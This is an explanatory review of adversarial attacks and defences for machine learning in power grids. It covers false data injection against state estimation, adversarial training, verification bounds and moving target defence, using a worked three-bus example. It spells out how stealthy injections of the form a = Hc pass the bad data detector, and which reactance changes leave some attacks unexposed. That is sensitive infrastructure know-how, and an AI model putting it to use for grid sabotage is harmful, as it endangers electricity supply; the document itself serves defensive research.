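# Adversarial Training and Moving Target Defence for Machine Learning in Power Grids

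## Learned components in power grids and how their inputs can be falsified

Power grid operators rely on readings from meters spread over a large area to keep supply and demand in balance. Operators and researchers increasingly apply machine learning to these readings to detect falsified measurements, forecast demand and wind, judge whether the grid is near instability, and suggest or take control actions. Small, deliberate changes to a model's inputs can make it fail. Two defences dominate the research on this problem. Adversarial training trains a model on the most damaging input changes its designers can find. Moving target defence (MTD) keeps changing the grid's settings or the models so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

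### From meters to the control room

Meters measure the power flowing along lines and the power entering or leaving the network at each bus, a node where lines, generators and loads meet. A telemetry system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) sends most readings to the control centre every few seconds. Newer instruments called phasor measurement units report at least several times a second. All these readings contain errors, so control-room software runs state estimation, which infers the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus from all the readings together. The power flowing along a line is roughly proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, so the angles give the flow on every line, including those without a meter.

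Operators use the estimated state for contingency analysis, in which they work out what would happen if a line or generator failed and whether to raise output somewhere beforehand. In 2012, PJM, which operates a large grid in the eastern United States, ran its state estimator every 60 seconds and monitored over 6,500 contingencies (Keyser, 2012, *Advanced Control Center Visualization Analytics And Smart Grid*). North American reliability standards require a real-time assessment every 30 minutes, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's overview of control-room tools. Some companies keep a second estimator. *Linear State Estimator Deployment* (Silva Saravia, 2022) describes one at the utility American Electric Power that uses data from 533 phasor units and serves as a backup when the main system fails.

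### The bad data detector and what passes it

Engineers often replace the full equations of power flow with a linear approximation, the DC power flow model, which leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power. State estimation then rests on one equation:

z = Hθ + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, θ the list of n unknown angles and e the meter errors. The matrix H depends on the layout of the grid and on the reactance of each line, which is the line's opposition to alternating current: the lower the reactance, the more power flows for a given angle difference. With more readings than unknowns, no set of angles fits every reading exactly. The estimator takes the angles that fit best and gives accurate meters more weight:

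θ̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W holds the reciprocal of each meter's error variance. What remains is the residual, r = ‖z − Hθ̂‖, the overall disagreement between the readings that arrived and the readings that the estimated state implies. The bad data detector raises an alarm when r exceeds a threshold τ. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, and all readings are scaled to the same precision, r² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. An operator can therefore set τ by deciding how often to put up with a false alarm.

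A broken meter usually trips this check, because its reading conflicts with its neighbours'. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that a coordinated falsification need not. Suppose an attacker adds a list of numbers a to the readings, and suppose that a = Hc for some list of angle shifts c. The altered readings are z + Hc = H(θ + c) + e, which is exactly what the meters would have reported if the true angles had been θ + c. The estimate moves by c, the readings it implies move by Hc, and the two shifts cancel:

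‖(z + Hc) − H(θ̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hθ̂‖ ≤ τ

False data injection means falsifying readings so that the estimated state is wrong. An injection is stealthy if it still fits the grid model and passes the bad data detector, as a = Hc does. Lowering the detector's threshold does not help against a = Hc, because the residual is the same with or without the attack.

Three buses are enough to see this happen. Join them in a triangle with three lines, each of reactance 0.1, and let bus 1 be the reference, with its angle fixed at zero. The unknowns are θ2 and θ3. One meter on each line gives the readings f12, f13 and f23, in that order. The flow on a line is the angle difference divided by the reactance, so

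f12 = −10θ2, f13 = −10θ3, f23 = 10θ2 − 10θ3

and the coefficients on the right are the rows of H. Three readings and two unknowns leave one spare check. Going round the triangle, the angle differences must add up to zero, which gives the loop condition:

x12 f12 + x23 f23 − x13 f13 = 0

On this grid, the bad data detector checks only how closely f12 + f23 matches f13. If the meters are equally accurate, the residual is |f12 + f23 − f13| / √3.

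In this example, the true angles are −0.05 at bus 2 and −0.08 at bus 3, and we ignore meter noise for now. A false shift of 0.01 at bus 2, with none at bus 3, adds (−0.1, 0, 0.1) to the readings.

| Reading | True flow | Added by the attacker | Reading that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| f12 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| f13 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| f23 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The falsified readings satisfy the loop condition, as the true ones did: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0. In truth 0.5 flows into bus 2 and 0.3 flows out, so customers there draw 0.2, but according to the falsified readings they draw nothing. Grid engineers commonly count in units of 100 megawatts, and on that scale the falsification hides 20 megawatts of demand without triggering an alarm.

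A clumsier falsification that lowers f12 by 0.1 and changes nothing else raises the residual to about 0.058. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the operator accepts false alarms 1% of the time, the threshold is about 0.026, so an alarm is almost certain. Smaller changes can still stay below the threshold, and lowering f12 alone by 0.04 would pass more often than not. Liu, Ning and Reiter extended their analysis to attackers who exploit this tolerance in addition to making a stealthy injection.

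An attacker's options depend first on which meters they can alter. On the triangle, a stealthy injection requires control of at least two meters, and any two are enough. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find a stealthy injection. Redundant readings therefore help the defender. If each of the three buses also has a meter for its net power, the same false shift at bus 2 requires changes to five of the six readings. Redundancy protects large grids less than this example suggests, because each bus connects to only a few others. In simulations on a standard 300-bus test system with 1,122 meters, altering ten meters was enough in most cases to inject a chosen error into one chosen state variable.

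The attacker must also know H, which Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged is hard. The grid's configuration changes often, through planned maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside guarded substations, and an experienced operator may notice something odd. The linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate as grids grow, so an injection built on it may have little effect on a large grid. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) explains that a stealthy injection exists for the full nonlinear equations too, but its form depends on the current state of the grid as well as on H.

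### Where the learned models sit

Since the residual cannot separate a stealthy injection from honest data, researchers turned to detectors that learn from past readings. For example, demand at bus 2 rarely vanishes within a minute. The loop condition does not capture such regularities, but a neural network trained on many normal and falsified sets of readings can learn them. Attack detection is the most studied use of machine learning in this literature, though other uses are much older. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* lists forecasting electricity demand with neural networks among the earliest uses of machine learning in grids.

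The harm a wrong output does depends on where the learned component is used. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), from an IEEE task force, lists the likely consequences. The table below adds the classifiers that other researchers have studied.

| Learned component | Typical inputs | Harm from a wrong output |
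|---|---|---|
| Attack detector | Meter readings, sometimes network traffic | Falsified readings pass as genuine and distort the operators' picture of the grid |
| Demand or wind forecaster | Past load, weather, building use | Operators schedule too much or too little generation and reserve |
| Stability or power-quality classifier | Grid state, voltage waveforms | An unsafe condition passes as safe, or a disturbance as normal |
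| Controller | Estimated state of the grid | Unsafe or destabilising control actions |

Grid operators use much less machine learning than the research might suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which manages 90% of the Texas load, lists two current uses and describes all others as potential. One tool forecasts the charge of storage plants and the demand of large flexible loads, and the other flags anomalies in market prices. Six system operators, from Australia, California, Denmark, Great Britain, Ireland and Texas, shared their experience in September 2024, and ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) records that most of them were exploring machine learning. Its use in stability assessment has got a little further in Europe, where the iTesla project built a toolbox based on decision trees to support the operation of the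 continent's transmission system.

Utilities can build a model themselves, buy a product that contains one, or install devices such as smart meters with a model inside. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, observed that smaller utilities tend to buy products and often lack the bargaining power to have them changed. This affects both defences, since a utility that cannot retrain its detector can hardly rotate it. Stewart and colleagues also advised that high-consequence actions, such as automatic protection of equipment, may need fallbacks and manual control in addition to any learned component. Where a utility follows that advice, a fooled model does less damage than the table indicates.

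### Adversarial examples under physical constraints

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a trained model gives the wrong output. For a model f, an input x with correct output y, and a loss L that grows as the model's output gets worse, the attacker seeks the change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays below a limit ε. Training instead holds the data fixed and adjusts the model to make L small. For a neural network, both tasks use gradients, which measure how fast L changes with each number in the calculation. The gradient with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change increases L the most.

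Researchers developed most adversarial attacks on images. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, a 2023 review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, explains why these attacks transfer poorly to grids. Unlike pixel values, power readings must jointly satisfy Kirchhoff's laws, and their normal range shifts with the season and the schedule. Grid quantities also change slowly because heavy machines have inertia, so a sudden jump looks suspicious. An attacker can obtain a whole image but may never see all the readings from a grid's scattered meters. An adversarial example on a grid therefore has to pass the existing error checks and obey the physics, and the attacker has to compute it in time to use it. It also has to change something in the grid's operation, because fooling the model alone achieves nothing.

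The triangle shows how much the physics limits the attacker. The best-known one-step method moves every input by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If it moves the three readings by 0.05 up, 0.05 down and 0.05 up, the loop condition fails. The residual is 0.087, above the bad data detector's threshold of 0.026, so that detector raises an alarm whatever the learned detector does. To avoid this alarm, the change must have the form Hc. That leaves the attacker two free directions out of three, and the most damaging direction for the model may lie outside them.

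Zografopoulos and colleagues describe the same effect in a comparison between image classifiers and learned detectors of false data. On images, a stronger perturbation quickly fools the classifier while the picture hardly changes. On grid data, the success rate stays low and the residual climbs, so the bad data detector triggers before the attack begins to work. Later attack methods start from a stealthy injection and reshape it into adversarial false data, which are falsified readings that pass both the bad data detector and the learned one. Concealment weakens these attacks too, because the readings tend to move further from the original injection as the success rate rises, and so keep less of its intended effect.

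Physical constraints on grid data are not a sufficient defence on their own. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) reports that constraints between features offer significant resistance to attack methods that ignore them, but it also presents a systematic way to find perturbations that respect them. A detector that withstands an attack borrowed from image research may therefore still be vulnerable to one that respects these constraints. Some learned models can also be misled by changes to very few inputs. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) targets a neural network that predicts voltages in place of a full power-flow calculation. Its search produced voltage errors of 0.04 to 0.06, on a scale where 1 is the nominal voltage, in 64 of 90 cases, and most of those 64 needed changes to two inputs or fewer.

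The bad data detector does not protect some learned components. Forecasting models take in weather feeds and other data from outside services, and no loop condition links a temperature to a line flow. An attacker who falsifies this data has fewer constraints to satisfy than one who falsifies meter readings.

Studies differ in how strictly they require attacks to obey grid physics. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) uses "physics-feasible" to mean that the experimenters recompute the altered measurements through the test grid's power-flow model, so that every falsified snapshot is a valid operating point of that model. The paper treats stealth against state estimation with the full nonlinear equations as a separate requirement. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) limits most of its attacks only by size, in a compressed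 version of the data, and adds a physics-respecting attacker on its simulated grids. Because of this difference, detection rates from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

### An early demonstration

Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) explicitly raised the question of adversarial vulnerability in power systems research with *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* They tested two models, neither of them an attack detector, and assumed the attacker had no access to either. The attacker trained a substitute model on the data, found changes that misled it, and applied those changes to the real target. This works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability.

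The first target was a power quality classifier, which labels voltage waveforms as normal or as one of three disturbances (sags, impulses or distortion). Chen, Tan and Deka generated 200 signals of each kind, held back a quarter for testing and trained a three-layer neural network that classified 97.5% of the test signals correctly. In the paper's case study, altering 40% of the entries in each signal at a noise level of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 67.5%. A technician would have read some of the altered signals correctly. The paper's introduction reports that over 70% of the adversarial signals were misclassified, but the case study's figure is safer to use because its settings are stated.

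The second target was a model that forecast the energy use of a simulated twelve-storey office building in Seattle from inputs such as temperature setpoints and occupancy. Its average error was 5.29% on clean data. Changing a tenth of the input entries raised the error to 25.90% at the lowest noise level and 55.37% at the highest. At that level, the average change was 1.86% for the temperature inputs but a substantial 12.36% for the occupancy figures.

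The experiment showed that such models can fail in this way, but little more. No bad data detector, or operator with a second source, checked the altered inputs. The paper does not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so it does not show how much of the harm came from the attack's deliberate design. The attacker had the model's training data but not the model itself, and a grid company might guard the data as closely as the model.

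### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, its weights and its training data, and can compute gradients directly. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, which usually means having similar data and training a substitute model on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no knowledge of the model and can at most feed it inputs and watch the outputs. Papers define these terms differently. Chen, Tan and Deka called their attack black-box although it used the training data. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, the grey-box attacker has the defender's data and the same preprocessing steps, which is a lot of access for partial knowledge. According to *HKD-ACPA* (2026), most existing attack methods assume either full access or repeated queries to the live model. The attacker in that paper has only local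 measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs, which may be closer to what an intruder in one substation could collect.

All of this concerns the attacker's knowledge of the model. An attacker may know the model without knowing the grid, represented by the matrix H, or vice versa.

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack to defeat it. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* tests an adaptive attacker who queries the deployed detector and adjusts to its responses. It also tests weaker attackers, who search at random or rely on a substitute detector, and one who alters network data as well. A defence can do well against an attacker who is unaware of it but fail against one who knows how it works. Grid monitoring runs for years with few changes, which gives a patient intruder time to learn how it works.

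### Two defences

In adversarial training, designers search for the worst change to each training example within a stated limit and train the model to give the right answer on the changed versions. They repeat the search as the model improves. Mathematically, this is a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem inside it. The resulting defence is static, meaning it does not change after deployment, and it can reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary data.

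Moving target defence (MTD) makes the attacker's knowledge out of date. Physical MTD changes the grid itself, usually by altering the reactance of transmission lines with attached D-FACTS devices, so that an injection built on the old measurement matrix H no longer fits. MTD for machine learning uses a pool of different models that vote on each input, and the operator replaces them from time to time. Zografopoulos and colleagues call MTD promising against adaptive attackers, but their assessment is not independent, because two of them, Yexiang Chen and Subhash Lakshminarayana, also designed one of the leading schemes of this kind.

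### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for these defences comes from very different sources, so counting it all together would mislead. The result about a = Hc is proved for every attack of that form and every threshold, provided that the linear model holds and the attacker knows H. A simulation result, such as the 67.5% above, applies to one test system, one attack method and one limit on the size of the change, and a stronger attack developed later can lower it. Competitions between automatic controllers measure whether a simulated grid keeps running while an opponent disables lines. This is closer to what an operator cares about, but the results depend on how good the opponent is. Experiments with adaptive attackers are fewer and harder to run, but they deserve more weight on whether a defence still works once attackers know about it. Test beds use real devices and delays on a small scale.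 Records from operating grids show what intruders have done, for example in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but they cannot test a defence that was not in place at the time.

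## The mathematics of adversarial training

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training chooses a model's weights, written θ, so that the loss L is small on average over the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over pairs of an input x and its correct output y. S is the set of changes that the designers assume an attacker can make, such as all changes that move no input by more than ε. The attacker's problem is the inner maximisation, and the designer's is the outer minimisation. If the loss is small at the inner maximum, no change in S can fool the model on those inputs. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

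One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search, for each example, for the change in S that raises the loss most.
3. Add these changes to the examples and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient.

The next training update uses a new batch and a new search, because the weights have moved and the old changes may no longer be the worst. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient in step 3 is the correct one for the whole problem if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true worst case, but neither condition holds exactly for a neural network. A search of ten gradient steps makes training take about eleven times as much computation as usual, and a utility has to repeat this whenever it retrains the model.

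### Searching for the worst change

The cheapest search is the one-step method from the last section, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as a straight line near the input. On a straight line each input contributes separately, so the best the attacker can do is push every one of them to the limit in its harmful direction:

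δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Small changes to many inputs add up. If a model weighs 1,000 inputs with an average weight of 0.5, moving each by 0.01 shifts the model's score by 5.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and altered images, the rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the training images rarely include a damaging one.

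The straight-line approximation fails where the loss function is curved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. After each step it projects the result back into S by replacing it with the nearest allowed point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that a model that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. They acknowledged that isolated, much worse points might exist. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended image models with a fixed set of attacks, now lists the model's accuracy at 44.04%.

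FGSM and PGD both fix the size of the change and maximise the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, by minimising

‖δ‖² + k · g(x + δ)

where g is positive as long as the model answers correctly and drops to zero once it does not. The constant k sets how much a wrong answer is worth in extra size, and the attacker tunes it by trial. *AdaGAT* (2025), a paper on training image models, credits Carlini and Wagner with a whole family of optimisation-based attacks. Designers mostly use such searches to evaluate a model, since solving a full optimisation for every training example is slow.

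Several attacks on grid models are also designed to find the smallest change. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest change that would alter the label of a voltage waveform. They did not use the Carlini-Wagner method because it relies on pixel values having a fixed range, which power signals lack. They also found it hard to justify a single limit ε for every point of a waveform. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, the methods that turn a stealthy injection into adversarial false data do build on Carlini-Wagner.

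### A linear example

For example, a detector with two inputs might compute the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and raise an alarm when the score is positive. A falsified input (1, 0.5) scores 1.0, so the detector catches it. The attacker wants to push the score below zero.

| Changes allowed | Worst change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.0 |
| Up to 0.2 per input | (−0.2, +0.2) | 0.4 |
| Up to 0.4 per input | (−0.4, +0.4) | −0.2 |
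| Up to 0.4, both inputs moving together | (−0.4, −0.4) | 0.6 |

FGSM is exact here because the model is linear. The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 3ε, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds one third. The smallest change by Euclidean length, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, is (−0.4, +0.2), which brings the score to exactly zero.

With a limit of 0.4, the search on this example returns the input (0.6, 0.9), which scores −0.2. One training step on that input, using the standard loss for such a detector, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, and a step size of 0.5, moves the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.16, −0.75) and the offset from −0.5 to about −0.23. The worst-case score rises from −0.2 to 0.40, so the detector now catches this falsified input whatever the attacker does within the limit. An ordinary training step on the unaltered input raises the worst-case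 score only to 0.08. The adversarial step also cuts the sum of the weights' absolute values from 3 to 2.92, which reduces how far the attacker can lower the score, while the ordinary step increases the sum to 3.07.

If physics forces both inputs to move by the same amount, the weights partly cancel, and the score falls by only ε times |2 − 1|. With the same limit of 0.4, the score stays at 0.6 or above, and the attacker would need a change of more than 1.0 to escape detection. Training against this restricted set does not penalise large weights that nearly cancel. Joint changes lower the score of a detector with weights (20, −19) no more than that of one with (2, −1), but independent changes of 0.4 could lower it by 15.6. Training therefore makes a model insensitive only to the changes that the designers put in S. If S is too narrow, the detector stays exposed to changes that an attacker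 can make, and if it is too wide, training suppresses signals that the detector could safely have used.

### Restricting the changes to grid physics

For a detector of false data, the natural choice of S is the set of stealthy changes, which have the form Hc. Designers can restrict the search to this set by looking for the worst list of angle shifts c and computing the change as Hc. The gradient with respect to c is Hᵀ∇ₓL, so each search step needs one extra matrix multiplication.

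In the triangle grid of the last section, a detector with weights (1, −1, 1) on the readings f12, f13 and f23 computes f12 − f13 + f23, which the loop condition sets to zero. For these weights Hᵀw is zero, so no change of the form Hc moves the score, and adversarial training restricted to such changes does not penalise these weights. Training against independent changes of 0.05 per reading shrinks the weights, because those changes can shift the score by 0.15. The detector would then lose some of its ability to notice readings that violate the physics.

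The limit on the size of changes in S must also be small compared with the injections that the detector is meant to catch. The false shift of 0.01 at bus 2 added (−0.1, 0, 0.1) to the readings. If S contains consistent changes of up to 0.1 per reading, one of them is (0.1, 0, −0.1), which restores the true readings. The training procedure would still label the result an attack, and so train the detector to raise alarms on untampered data.

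Zografopoulos and colleagues describe the change of attack intensity, which measures how much a perturbation alters the original injection. A value close to one means that the perturbation largely preserves the attacker's aim. Designers could set a minimum value for this measure to exclude from S the perturbations that defeat the attacker's purpose.

### Accuracy on ordinary data

A model's error under attack consists of the inputs it already gets wrong and the inputs it gets right but would get wrong after an allowed change. Reducing the second kind of error can increase the first. Suppose one reading is either +1 or −1, and its sign gives the right answer 90% of the time. A hundred other readings are each weakly informative, averaging 0.3 in the right direction with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A model that averages these hundred readings is right 99.9% of the time, but only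 0.1% of the time if an attacker shifts every reading by 0.6 in the wrong direction. A model that uses only the first reading is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.6 cannot change that reading's sign, but without an attack it is almost ten percentage points less accurate than the averaging model.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that found this trade-off to be inherent and not a product of poor training. It also cites later work arguing that better definitions or procedures can reconcile the two aims. In early experiments on digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error on ordinary images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The disagreement is largely about how much of a task's accuracy comes from faint signals that an attacker can alter. On a grid this depends on S, because a detector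 trained only against changes of the form Hc can still use every signal that those changes cannot affect. A later section covers the losses in accuracy measured in simulations of grid models.

Researchers have worked most on adversarial training for images, so image benchmarks show how far the method has come. The table lists the best-performing models on the leaderboard. The limit is the largest change allowed to each pixel's value on its 255-step scale. The last column shows how much accuracy robust models lose on average on ordinary images, compared with ordinary models of the same architecture.

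| Image set and limit | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Average cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8 steps | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 steps | 75.22% | 42.66% | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4 steps | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points (30 models) |

The figures for CIFAR come from RobustBench, and those for ImageNet and for the cost come from Bunzel. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Adversarial training greatly improves robustness, but the best model still fails on about a quarter of the images under changes people would barely notice. When Bunzel assembled the comparison in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so these results don't cover methods published since. The ImageNet figure may also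 be too high, because that model uses an add-on called MeanSparse, and stronger attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with the same add-on cut its accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%.

These percentages do not apply to grid models, which have different inputs and a different S, but they suggest that robust accuracy falls well short of ordinary accuracy even after years of concentrated work on fixed, public data sets.

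### Overfitting and changes in the grid

A low loss during adversarial training means only that the search used in training found nothing worse. A model can adapt to that search, for example by bending its loss surface so that the single FGSM step points the wrong way while damaging changes remain nearby. Mądry and colleagues noted such shortcomings in one-step training. RobustBench lists several defences that once looked sound and now score close to zero, including one at 0.28% and another at 0.00%. Zografopoulos and colleagues likewise argue that defences for grid models protect mainly against attack patterns already seen. Experiments with attackers who know the defence test directly for this weakness.

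Adversarial training can also lead to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training examples keeps rising as training continues, while accuracy on attacked examples outside the training set begins to fall. Checking ordinary validation data can miss this. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, the error on ordinary validation images stayed flat while the error on attacked ones changed, so they used the attacked images to decide when to stop training. More data also helps. The leading CIFAR-10 model trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 real ones in the original training set. Grid researchers can generate unlimited readings from a simulator, but a model trained on them learns the simulator's regularities, and recorded attacks are scarce.

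Mądry and colleagues' formula averages over a fixed distribution of data, but the distribution of grid readings shifts with the seasons and as new plants connect. A change in the grid's layout also alters S. If a storm takes line 2–3 of the triangle out of service, f23 reads zero and the loop condition disappears. An attacker can then alter f12 alone, by any amount, and pass the bad data detector. The learned detector was never trained on such a change, because on the complete triangle it broke the loop condition and lay outside S. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that learned classifiers may generalise poorly to new configurations and operating states. Designers can reduce the problem by training on many layouts and seasons, each with its own H, but a single model then has to work for all of them. Mądry and colleagues found that robust training needs much larger neural networks even for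 a single distribution.

### Proving a bound on the worst case

A search for adversarial examples can show that a model is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better search may succeed. Verification computes a bound that the model's output cannot cross for any perturbation in S, so the true worst case lies between the strongest attack found and this bound. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treated verification as a field alongside testing and attacks.

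Interval bounds, the simplest method, replace each input with a range and carry the ranges through the network layer by layer. In the linear example, a limit of 0.2 gives x₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The score lies between 0.4 and 1.6, so the detector provably raises its alarm. With more layers the ranges become too wide, because the method treats units as independent even when they share inputs. Suppose one unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁, and the output is the first minus the second. The output always equals x₂ and so never falls below 0.3. Interval bounds put the first unit between 1.1 and 1.9 and the second between 0.8 and 1.2, which gives a lower bound of −0.1 for the output.

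The same looseness makes interval bounds include physically impossible readings. For the linear detector with both inputs moving together, the true worst score at a limit of 0.4 is 0.6, but a box around the two inputs contains a point that scores −0.2, so the verifier would reject a detector that is safe against every physically possible change. One way to fix this is to treat the multiplication by H as an extra first layer and put the range on c, so that every point the verifier considers is a consistent set of readings.

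Mixed-integer search finds the exact worst case for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, and within a given pattern of on and off units the network is linear. A solver assigns a yes-or-no variable to each unit and searches all the patterns for the worst case, discarding groups of patterns when a bound shows that they cannot contain it. Physical constraints such as δ = Hc enter as linear equations. Large networks are difficult because 50 undecided units already allow about 10¹⁵ patterns.

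Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without analysing the network. It classifies many copies of the input, each with added random noise of standard deviation σ, and takes the majority answer. If the winning answer has probability p under the noise, no δ shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this limit is 0.32. Length is the square root of the summed squares over all inputs, so a change of length 0.32 spread evenly over the 1,122 meters of the 300-bus test system alters each reading by just under 0.01. The guarantee is statistical, because the defender estimates p from samples, and it applies only to the majority vote, not to the original network. The noise also reduces accuracy, and on a grid it produces readings that violate physical laws unless the defender adds it to c.

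Training for provable robustness has so far reduced accuracy far more than adversarial training has. RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% under attack. The best attack on it leaves 32.64%, so the proof is nearly tight, but the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. The top-ranked network has 73.71% accuracy under attack, but that figure is unproven.

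Xu's (2024) doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, *Blending Data and Model for Robust and Secure Power System Operation*, applies both approaches to demand forecasting. The forecasts feed a calculation that chooses generator output within the network's limits, and Xu trained the forecaster against changes in its inputs and uncertain parameters in that calculation. He formulated the search for the worst input change as an exact mixed-integer problem and applied it to an ordinarily trained forecaster and two adversarially trained ones, with limits of 0.02 and 0.03. He also derived interval bounds for the forecaster and the calculation together. These are more useful to an operator than bounds on the forecast alone, because forecast errors matter only through their effect on generation.

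Tian and colleagues drew on the theory of provable robustness for power quality classifiers, but they used it to construct attacks, not to certify a model. Both works analyse a network outside a control room. A certificate for a network in service would hold for one set of weights and one set of allowed changes, so an operator would need to verify the network again after retraining it. A bound on consistent changes would also need to be verified again after any switching action that alters H, even if the weights stay the same.

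## The mathematics of moving the grid or the model

Both forms of MTD change something the attacker has already learned, either the measurement matrix H or the models in the detector.

### Changing a line's reactance

Moving target defence comes from computer networks, where defenders change machines' addresses and the routes between them so that what an intruder has learned about the network goes out of date. On a transmission grid, operators can instead change the reactance of the lines, using D-FACTS (distributed flexible AC transmission system) devices. These are light enough to hang from a line, and they raise or lower its reactance on command from the control centre. Engineers designed them to steer power away from congested lines. Xu gives 20% to 50% of a line's normal reactance as the typical limit on the change.

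A line's reactance x enters H as 1/x in every row that involves the line's flow, so changing x turns H into a new matrix H'. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks*, assumed an attacker who knows H and can read and alter meter readings, but who cannot enter the control centre and needs hours or days of readings to work out H'. The defence also depends on keeping secret the commands that change reactance. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, considered this feasible because commands sent to a few devices perhaps once an hour are much easier to encrypt than the stream of meter readings.

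In the triangle grid, suppose the operator raises the reactance of line 1–2 from 0.1 to 0.12 and leaves the other two lines alone. The loop condition becomes

0.12 f12 + 0.1 f23 − 0.1 f13 = 0

and for equally accurate meters the residual is

r = |x12 f12 + x23 f23 − x13 f13| / √(x12² + x23² + x13²)

The false shift of 0.01 at bus 2 added (−0.1, 0, 0.1) to the readings. These additions cancelled under the old reactances, but under the new ones they contribute 0.12 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.002, and dividing by 0.185 gives a residual of about 0.011. With perfect meters, any residual above zero would expose the attack. With meter errors of standard deviation 0.01, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.026 and the chance of an alarm is only about 7%. With errors of 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.052 and the chance of an alarm falls to about 2%, only slightly above the 1% false alarm rate.

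A false shift of 0.01 at bus 3 adds (0, −0.1, −0.1). Line 1–2 does not connect to bus 3, so its new reactance multiplies a zero and the injection still passes. The table compares this move with three others. Its middle columns give the residual that each false shift of 0.01 leaves before noise.

| Lines changed | Shift at bus 2 | Shift at bus 3 | Old injections that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
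| x12 to 0.12 | 0.011 | 0 | Any shift at bus 3 alone |
| x12 and x23 to 0.12 | 0 | 0.010 | Any shift at bus 2 alone |
| x12 to 0.12, x13 to 0.08 | 0.011 | 0.011 | Equal and opposite shifts at buses 2 and 3 |
| All three to 0.12 | 0 | 0 | All of them |

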